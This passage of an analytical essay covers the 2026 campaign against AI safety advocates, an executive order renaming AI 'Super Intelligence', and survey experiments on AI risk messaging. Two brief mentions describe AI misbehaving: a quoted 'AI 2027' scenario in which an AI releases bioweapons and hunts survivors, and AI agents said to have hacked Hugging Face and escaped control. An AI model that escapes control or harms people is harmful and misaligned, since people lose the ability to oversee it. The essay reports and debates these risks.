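The attacks on X came from well beyond Trump and his advisers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, Johnston (2026) tried to trace their source. Johnston is not neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stronger safety commitments from AI companies.

Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the case against AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack and charted how often the accounts used each one. They included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine had long circulated at a lower level, and each jumped immediately after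 Coxon resigned.

Critics attacked METR, a small technical organisation that few people outside the field had heard of. Johnston thinks they probably did so because Amodei's essay had just named it as a possible evaluator. If so, at least some of them were trying to undermine a specific policy proposal by attacking the people who would carry it out.

Johnston traced much of the posting to accounts connected with the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. They included the industry-affiliated advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. They also included Marc Andreessen's investment firm a16z, which funds some of the advocacy, and Alliance for the Future, which opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. The White House shared the Defense Department's post that set "Americanism"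 against effective altruism.

A serious limit of Johnston's method is that he chose the accounts because they were pushing this story, which made it almost certain that he would find them pushing it. His charts show when these accounts posted more, but not what share of all the argument about AI came from them. They also don't show whether safety advocates were posting even more, because he did not chart a comparison group of advocates, whose posts presumably also rose sharply that week. Keyword searches can also miss attacks that use unexpected words and include posts that only quote an attack.

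A sudden jump also doesn't prove coordination. The biggest AI story of the year had just broken, and people who disliked AI regulation could say so without being told to. Johnston himself found heavy posting from people with no known ties to the industry, among them Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". He also found a few left-wing accounts, such as Jim Stewartson's, that dismissed the fears as industry hype.

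Johnston does show that people with a financial or political stake in unregulated AI were prominent in a campaign that accused others of having a hidden stake. He grants that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets." But neither a16z's money nor Dustin Moskovitz's funding of safety groups shows that either side's arguments are wrong.

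### The charge of a funded campaign

Critics on the right usually claimed that somebody had organised the panic. Pinsker (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, put "AI doomerism" alongside Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, in a headline about political deception. Basu reports that Sacks and his co-hosts tied the supposed psyop to the coming elections and to the companies' fear of competition from open-source AI, which anybody can download and run. Sacks had also added former Biden officials to his "Doomer Industrial Complex".

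The most detailed version came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepts that Coxon is a talented researcher who won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that his "doomerism seems heartfelt". But he objects to the popular story of a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and got scared. In his account, Coxon was a doomer before he joined OpenAI, and chose his moment with the help of a network of effective altruists practised at getting media attention.

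If Goertzel is right about all of this, it undermines the story of a sudden conversion, and journalists should have mentioned it. It would not make the warning a fraud, because campaigners of every kind time their announcements and ask friends to share them. By Goertzel's own account, Coxon also left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, which is an expensive thing to do for publicity.

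The other version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which big companies ask for rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. JD Vance had raised this suspicion in Paris, and it is often justified in other industries. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that the executives were saying the same things before they had companies to protect. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, he joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to reduce the danger from superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he mainly worked on safety and hoped rival AI developers could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a lawyer, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley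 recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to hold back competitors. It is weaker evidence about the particular rules he now supports, because a sincere person can easily persuade himself that the safest policy is also one that suits his company. Each proposed rule still needs checking for that bias. Alexander also says that plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", and there is some market evidence for this. Share prices slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, since slower AI development could mean fewer orders for advanced chips and data-centre materials.

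### The charge of hype

Critics on the left often agreed with Sacks that the companies had an ulterior motive, but thought it was to promote AI. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth "sinking a massive share of society's resources into". Tenbarge called apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation, while the public suffers from AI pollution, disinformation and fake nude images. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, many anxious people messaged her. Some wondered what a company would gain by announcing that it might wipe out humanity, which she thought was a fair question.

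Josh Marshall, who edits the liberal site Talking Points Memo, changed his emphasis over the month. In *Inside a Perfect Storm*, published two days after the resignation, he reported the long-standing suspicion that talk of extinction was part of the "AI hype machine". He rejected the simplest version of that suspicion because many of the people developing the technology were plainly worried. By 6 October he was asking *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* That article coins the term "REL nexus" for the rationalists, effective altruists and long-termists whom he found both inside the AI companies and among the people sounding the alarm. The term is another outsider label, though less insulting than "doomer", and Marshall says he made it up only because he did not know a better one.

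The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. In his view, calling AI terribly dangerous flatters those engineers as much as calling it wonderful. He thinks they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He says journalists therefore asked Coxon and Hubinger what the odds were, when they should have asked why building AI made someone an expert on the end of the world. His example is a BBC interview in which the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god" when Geoffrey Hinton said that Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was "not unreasonable".

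Alexander answers the hype charge by citing experts who have nothing to sell. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that many of those raising the alarm gave up money to do it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. By contrast, Yann LeCun, the most famous sceptic among the pioneers of modern AI, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

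Alexander oversimplifies when he lists Hinton among the experts with no ties to a big AI company, since Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak freely. The survey is better evidence against Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story. Two of Ball's own examples, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, also count against it, because they were warning about AI from universities more than ten years ago.

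Ball's point about expertise still holds, though. Academic AI researchers know more than most people about how models work, but they have no special training in how a society might collapse or defend itself. Marcus agrees. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but objects that nobody in their camp has explained in convincing detail how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing every human.

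Marcus also makes a version of the hype charge that is about the effect of the warnings, whereas Alexander's evidence shows only that the motives are honest. He thinks ten years of sincere "Doomer" talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, because every warning that AI could kill everyone persuades investors to put in billions more. This is hard to test, since investors also had the products to look at, but Hinton and Bengio could be completely sincere and still be helping to attract investment in the technology they fear.

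In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. He notes that Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf thinks, the public should take him "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Karpf concludes that the companies need more regulation, whereas Trump's criticism of them had led him to demand none.

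The explanations from right and left also contradict each other, since the warnings cannot easily be both a plot to inflate the industry and a plot to wreck it. But with either explanation, a listener can dismiss the warnings without considering whether they are true.

### Pinker, Alexander and the line between safety and doom

Steven Pinker did consider whether it was true. He had been sceptical of AI catastrophe since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and in September 2026 some of his social media posts annoyed Alexander so much that Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined in an open letter on 26 September. He said that competitive debates were a poor way to find the truth, and gave four arguments against the doomers' scenarios.

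Pinker's first argument is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to AI and ends in omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

Alexander replied on 6 October that he needed only a much simpler claim, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still and eventually surpass people. He added that abilities do tend to rise together. Studies of rats and primates have found a general factor behind different mental skills, and the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. He then noted that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome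 simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two, which GPT-4 did without trouble. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

Alexander won this part of the argument. Pinker's forecasts were poor and erred in the direction his theory would suggest. But an AI that is better than people at nearly everything would not necessarily want to kill them, or succeed if it tried, and the case for extinction depends on both.

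Pinker attacked the weakest-looking of those steps in his long essay of 23 November. It opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and then hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker points out that "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the likeliest year for the crucial events, and that 2027 was now six weeks away, though he concedes that the median forecasts were later. He also quotes Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. The higher estimate comes from an essay in which Alexander explained why he was not as much of a doomer as some other people.

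Alexander and Pinker therefore drew the line for "doomer" in different places. Alexander put it somewhere above 33 per cent, which made Yudkowsky a doomer. Pinker counted Alexander as one too. Pinker's distinction between AI safety and AI doom allows him to support sensible precautions without accepting a story about drones. The distinction is real, since plenty of engineers work on reliability and never think about extinction.

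In September, though, the same document could contain both "safety" and "doom" arguments. Amodei's first step, outside inspectors with good access, is an ordinary safety measure with a precedent in banking, but one of his reasons for it was the risk of an out-of-control swarm of AI agents. Readers who label him "doom" for that reason may reject a proposal that would make sense even if the chance of extinction were zero, while those who label him "safety" have to ignore part of his argument.

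### Did the stigma reach the public?

The *Politico* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk to humanity's survival came out two days after Trump's posts. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that 17 per cent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 thought it was "almost certain to happen", the same share as among Kamala Harris's voters. This suggests that fear of AI had not become a sign of being on the left.

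Another poll they cite, which bears more directly on the charges of hype and hoax, found that 60 per cent of the electorate, and 65 per cent of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Sixty per cent also wanted the United States to slow AI down to make sure it was safe, even if China got ahead, which was the opposite of what Trump was telling them.

These numbers come from the middle of September, so many people may have answered before they heard Trump call the danger a hoax. The polls also measured opinions of AI and its executives, and Hashim and colleagues report no questions about "doomers" or effective altruists. People can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still dislike the campaigners who say so, particularly if they know only that the campaigners care about shrimp.

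Republican candidates acted as if the label did not sway voters. Senator Susan Collins of Maine talked about balancing AI's promise with its risks, and Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said "we must slow down development of AI." In Colorado, a campaign group that Trump had helped to fund attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres.

None of this made AI a leading issue. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to voters had risen more in one week than in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd, about the same as crime. Democrats kept campaigning mainly on the cost of living.

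Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The newsletter Transformer judged afterwards that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and the industry's groups had done badly, although AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Its editor, Hashim, had called Trump's stance terrible policy and terrible politics, so he was probably pleased with that reading. The landslide also makes the results hard to interpret, because candidates can win for reasons unrelated to the groups that backed them. Still, support from a safety group was not an obvious handicap, despite months of attacks on "doomers".

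The campaign probably had more effect on people in politics. Johnston thought it was working "in many ways" because politicians and the White House had started repeating its message. They could block regulation regardless of the polls. Despite the campaign, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for new AI laws in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the size of the risk depends on what companies and governments choose to do.

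## "Super Intelligence": a government renames the technology

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax, President Trump signed an executive order telling the agencies he controls to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the people who had tried to replace labels in this field were worried about AI, but Trump wanted companies to build it faster. He chose a term that many of his opponents used as a warning.

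### What the order changes

The White House published the order as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order is numbered 14434 and applies to official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the central sentence, under which agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting".

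The order has wide exceptions. Agencies do not have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants, and they must follow the order only as far as the law permits. The order sets no date for the switch. Statutes still use the term "artificial intelligence" because only Congress can amend them.

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as AI, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The legal definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. This is broad enough to include email spam filters.

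Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term and any changes to the existing definition of AI. Wiley expected him to build on his 23 September speech to the UN Security Council. In it, he had talked about SI's promise for science and the economy and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. The proposal could affect the main federal AI statute, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise government AI research.

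### Why "artificial" had to go

Trump had tried out the new name at the UN General Assembly about a week before he signed the order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that the old name implied the tools only copied human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy had introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The order says today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" then.

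These points are reasonable. In everyday English "artificial" often means a poor substitute, as in artificial flavouring. And by September 2026 OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which no human had managed. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the new term "acknowledges the direction" of a revolution already under way. But "super" is more accurate only for the strongest systems, and the order applies it to all AI systems.

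*Politico* described the motive differently, calling the order "an effort to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The timing fits that description, since Trump signed the order three weeks after Coxon's resignation, when polls already showed that most Americans saw AI as a danger and disliked the rush to build data centres.

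Those polls show that AI had a bad reputation, but they don't show that the name caused it. Someone who dislikes a data centre because it raises their electricity bill would face the same bill if it were called an SI data centre. Trump may also enjoy renaming things. Stanciuc notes that Trump had already renamed a gulf and a lake.

He polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". Those were the only two options, so the poll does not show that anyone was unhappy with "artificial intelligence".

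### How a warning became praise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to make "superintelligence" a word of warning, with his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He used the word for an intellect that far outperforms people at nearly everything. That definition is neutral, and Bostrom thought such a machine could do enormous good. But much of the book is about how people might lose control of it, and many readers learned the word at the same time as they learned about that concern.

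The Future of Life Institute later used the word in an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

AI companies had already begun to use "superintelligence" more positively. In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence, which implies that superintelligence is dangerous but also a product worth building. A year later Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Linguists would call this shift toward a more positive meaning amelioration. Trump took it much further by applying the name to everything the companies had already sold, when they had used it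 for something they still hoped to build.

The spelling probably helped. Giella points out that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while Trump's version is two capitalized words. In the single word, "super" means "above" or "beyond", as in "supersonic". On its own, "super" usually means "excellent", which is clearly what Trump means. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said on 4 December. People also took the technical adjective in "Friendly AI" in its everyday sense. MIRI found that a nuisance, but the everyday sense of "super" is what appeals to Trump.

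He has not fully dropped the older meaning. In the same remarks he said the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that". Some people in the industry also still use the word as Bostrom did. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently urged leaders not to hand society over to AI. He wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field.

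### Banning "superintelligence" when the government is for it

The two meanings now conflict in Washington. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to *Reason* magazine in November, would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. In early December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

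The Energy Department has announced grants to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". One of the projects is an AI system for reasoning about what lies underground. "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same, so someone who heard on the radio about both the grants and Sanders wanting to ban superintelligence might think he wants to ban projects like this one.

This confusion is worse for campaigns than for laws, because a slogan is too short to define its terms. A bill can include a definition, which a court would normally apply whatever an agency's press office writes. "Ban superintelligence" was a useful demand partly because it sounded narrow enough that people could support it and keep their chatbots. If the government calls the chatbots Super Intelligence, opponents can say the campaigners want to take them away. Opponents can also say that superintelligence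 has arrived and humanity is still here, which would be true of the chatbots but irrelevant to what the campaigners fear.

The new name could also help the campaigners. They have spent years trying to persuade people that superintelligence might come soon, and now the president says it is here. People who already worry about AI may not find "Super Intelligence" reassuring, especially if they have heard the word in its older sense.

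A statute making "Super Intelligence" the legal term for all AI would cause more serious trouble, because every later law restricting superintelligence would have to explain that it meant something else. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks Congress will not adopt the term this way. On 1 December he wrote that he could "guarantee" Congress would not say "SI" from the following year, except about a frontier model that was close to or had reached "the high bar of super intelligence". He wrote the term as two words, as Trump does, but used it in Bostrom's sense. Democrats take control of both houses in January, so his prediction will probably hold.

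For businesses, the change is mostly a nuisance. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey, a lawyer who works on data privacy and AI, warns that they may have to manage two vocabularies. Federal documents will use "SI" while state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires keep using "AI", and the two terms may not always cover the same systems. A software company that fills in a federal form about its SI and a customer's form about its AI will have to work out whether both forms cover the same program. Wiley sees the same problem with international technical standards.

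### Who switched and who did not

The White House was slow to follow its own order. On 2 October its website still carried the slogan "Lead the World in AI". AI.gov, the government's AI strategy site, used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits, which kept a log of these pages, found on 29 October that the slogan had changed to "Lead the World in SI". AI.gov was now titled SI.gov and no longer used the old term, though the White House menu still had one link reading "AI.Gov".

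The fact sheet, however, used the new name on the first day and applied it to earlier policies. It mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order, and calls the previous administration's decisions "SI policies", a term that administration did not use. It did not change the title of "America's AI Action Plan".

The government gave new bodies the new name from the start. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, with Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

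Giella found that officials had mostly complied by December but that several departments mixed the two terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 projects from one Energy Department office have "AI" in their names or descriptions. One is AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations", so removing "AI" would require a new acronym. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the renamed American testing institute CAISI, said it was working to use "Super Intelligence" in its communications.

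These lapses look more like habit and old text than resistance, since agencies have no deadline for switching terms. California did resist the day after Trump signed, when Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used.

Companies can use whichever name they like, and a few executives adopted Trump's immediately. Michael Dell, the head of Dell Technologies, titled a product post "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the signing. Elon Musk wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests" ("fka" means "formerly known as"). It is hard to tell whether he was being loyal or joking.

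Several technology companies also signed a White House accord on Super Intelligence, a self-regulation agreement that *Deadline* reported was only "morally binding". Stanciuc described the signatures of Dario Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and three other executives as part of the order, but Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the accord was a separate document. Signing it is weak evidence that anyone had adopted the name, because an executive invited to the White House would have had little say over the title.

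Journalists have mostly kept "AI". Even Compton's headline, on a channel friendly to Trump, used the old name to explain the new one. In Trump's November interview on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, the interviewer and the network's transcript used "AI" throughout. Trump said that China's president was "all in to SI, as I call it", which suggests he knew that few other people used the name. By December he was saying that "people are calling it that".

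### "The enemy"

Trump has also treated the choice of term as a matter of loyalty. Giella reports that he called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On 27 October he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch terms, and promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old one in "all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban 'AI' Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant the ban to extend beyond the federal government.

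Trump can tell his own departments how to write, but the Constitution's protection of free speech prevents him from doing the same to newspapers. He can still penalize news organizations that refuse to use his terms. In February 2025 the White House kept Associated Press reporters out of some events because the agency went on writing "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump had renamed it the Gulf of America. A company that wants federal contracts could conclude that refusing to use the government's new name for AI would hurt its chances.

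The worry is that "SI" will become a test of a speaker's loyalty. A researcher who writes "AI" in a grant application is probably using the term she learned as a student, but an official who has heard the president talk about enemies might take it as defiance. When an executive writes "SI", nobody can be sure he thinks it is the better name. So far Giella and others have reported confusion rather than punishment.

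A loyalty test would also hinder the rebranding. If the aim was to free the technology from a bad reputation, the new name had to appeal to people who were suspicious of AI, many of whom also dislike Trump. Three days after the signing, *'Artificial' or 'super'?* (Schwartz, 2026) already presented the change as something that "MAGA", Trump's political movement, wanted. "Super Intelligence" acquired a partisan sense within days, because a politician had chosen it and a rival politician had ordered his staff not to use it, whereas "AI safety" took about ten years to acquire one.

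## What experiments show about names and attitudes

President Trump renamed AI, apparently hoping that people would like it better under another name. People who worry about AI have often had similar hopes for new names, and they have mostly chosen between names by arguing about them. MIRI, for example, looked for an alternative to "Friendly AI", and campaigners planned to say "AI security" to Republicans. Experiments are a better guide than argument, but few test AI labels directly. Most test something related, such as a description, a news story or an insult for some other group.

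### The name or the idea?

Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and donors, ran three pilot studies of terms connected with effective altruism. In one, it randomly split about 2,100 American adults into three groups. The first saw only names, such as "effective altruism" and "existential security". The second saw only short descriptions of the same things, and the third saw both. Everyone rated how much they liked each item on a seven-point scale.

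This design can distinguish a bad name from an unpopular idea. If people dislike a name but like its description, a new name should help. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, including the one that read about the idea without seeing the word. It was also the item people most often picked as their least favourite. Longtermists could find a better word, but many people would still not like the idea.

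"Global catastrophic risk reduction" did well, even when people saw only the name. "Existential security" did rather poorly. Most names became more popular once people read what they meant, mainly because many people had rated the name alone neutrally. Some of the apparent dislike of jargon is probably confusion about what it means.

The researchers also used a single description and randomly labeled it either "existential risk reduction" or "global catastrophic risk reduction." Neither name did badly when it came with the description. This is weak evidence that the word "existential" does little harm once people know what it refers to.

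In another of the studies, about 1,200 British adults rated seven items, each shown with its name and a description. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 out of 7, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. Rethink Priorities estimated that 78 per cent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, and 51 per cent would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction.

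"AI safety" was popular in Britain, but the study can't show how the term sounds to an American who associates it with Gemini's images of Black founding fathers. The study also took place well before the September 2026 campaign.

The remaining study surveyed about 1,400 Americans on eight causes, each described in either a moderate or a more controversial way. The moderate version of AI risk described making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one mentioned human extinction. Controversial versions were generally less popular. The gap was large for farm animals and for the welfare of digital minds, but there was no obvious gap for pandemics, even though the controversial version mentioned the destruction of humanity. Such language apparently doesn't always put people off, and Covid may have made it sound less far-fetched in this case.

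Each person in these studies rated several items, which encourages comparison between them. Someone who came across the word "longtermism" on its own in a newspaper might not mind it. Rethink Priorities itself advised people not to change their minds much until larger studies had repeated the results.

The study also set up prediction markets on six of the findings, where people could bet on the results without knowing them. The markets got four of the six wrong, for example by predicting that "effective giving" would beat "AI safety". This casts doubt on the judgments made in the debates about "alignment" and "AI accidents", where people relied on their own sense of how a name would sound to strangers.

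### Small changes of wording

In a US survey experiment published in 2019, researchers asked 2,000 people whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" need careful management, with each person seeing one of the three terms. The average answers were within a tenth of a point of each other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.146). But 82 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement, so a different name had little room to raise the figure.

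Names did affect what people thought the technology was. The same survey asked which of ten products, including Google Search and industrial robots, used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". The choice of term changed the answers for nine of the ten. "Super Intelligence" might likewise make people picture a different machine without making them like it more, and they might even like it less. Support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" was 0.24 points lower, on a five-point scale, than support for developing AI, though that gap reflects a more powerful technology as well as a different name.

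In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed much more of the wording. They took articles about chatbots and recommendation systems and prepared two versions of each, one describing the systems in human terms. For example, nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do" in that version, while in the other nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". People read seven or eight pages of one version and answered questions about AI before and after.

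Hou and colleagues' final sample was 815 people. When they combined the results for both technologies, the human-sounding language had no detectable effect on any of 13 measures. For 12 of them, the statistical evidence favoured no meaningful difference.

Ninety-seven of the participants instead read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Their opinion of AI's effect on society got clearly worse. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if their opinions had changed than if they had not. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The result was inconclusive for their views on whether humans might lose control of AI, which is central to the doomers' case.

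A few pages of argument changed at least one opinion, but a change of vocabulary did not. I would not extend this to "doomer", because neither "think" nor "mechanisms" expresses contempt for anyone.

Hou and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that described a car's AI with one of two positive words, "trustworthy" or "reliable", and also found no overall effect.

### "Safety" against "security"

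No published experiment seems to have shown some people "AI safety" and others "AI security" and compared their answers. Britain renamed its institute without any public evidence of this kind.

Pollsters tend to use "safety" and "security" together. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. The result doesn't show which half of the phrase people liked, and some may have been thinking about the security of personal data such as bank details.

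AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also doesn't isolate the effect of wording. It asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 about making companies adopt "safety and security measures". Voters preferred required safeguards to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. But when the only choices were a temporary ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63 to 17. The choices offered evidently affected the answers a great deal.

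A pollster could compare the words by giving each to a random half of the sample, but the sample would need to be bigger than the AI Policy Institute's. With the margin of error the institute reports, the two halves would have to differ by more than about eight percentage points to rule out chance.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many experiments on AI risk vary the story people read but not the labels. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the AI ethicists' complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their predictions in advance.

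Each participant saw either no headlines or a set of five with short opening texts. Each set covered either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

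The extinction headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised estimates of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this increase was weak in the third.

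One result from the second experiment supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measure with 4,800 new participants, they found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. The original 0.42-point difference was therefore probably due to chance as well.

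The experiment is good evidence that a reader can worry about two things at once. It is less useful for understanding competition for money or a legislature's time, because what is spent on one problem can't be spent on another. It is also little help in understanding labels, because it varied the danger people read about, not what the people warning about it were called.

### Extinction or jobs?

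In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This format prevents people from calling everything important.

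Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction and, last, existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with findings from psychology that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives.

The ranking is useful, but it shows only how the messages compare with each other. There was no control group to show what people would have thought without a message, so even the lowest-ranked one might persuade many people. Nor did anyone check whether the top-ranked messages led people to sign a petition or write to a politician. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, which is a problem for a paper about mobilising the public.

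Three messages are also very few to represent a theme, and a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health average. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did better than existential risk, although they are hardly less vivid reminders of death. That result fits the first psychological explanation badly, and the experiment did not test any of the explanations. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations, so they have practical experience of persuasion and a stake in the answer.

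The test also came before AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which gave campaigners a concrete example of AI escaping control. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held that July and August, in which people used dials to register their reactions to messages. According to Engagious, one sequence worked with men and women, conservative and liberal. It began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and finished with future catastrophe. Campaigners may not have to choose between current problems and future catastrophe. But the focus groups had no comparison group, so they can't show how much any part of the sequence changed people's minds.

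Other experiments confirm that content can matter, at least to the general public. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment. The positive information lowered support for regulation.

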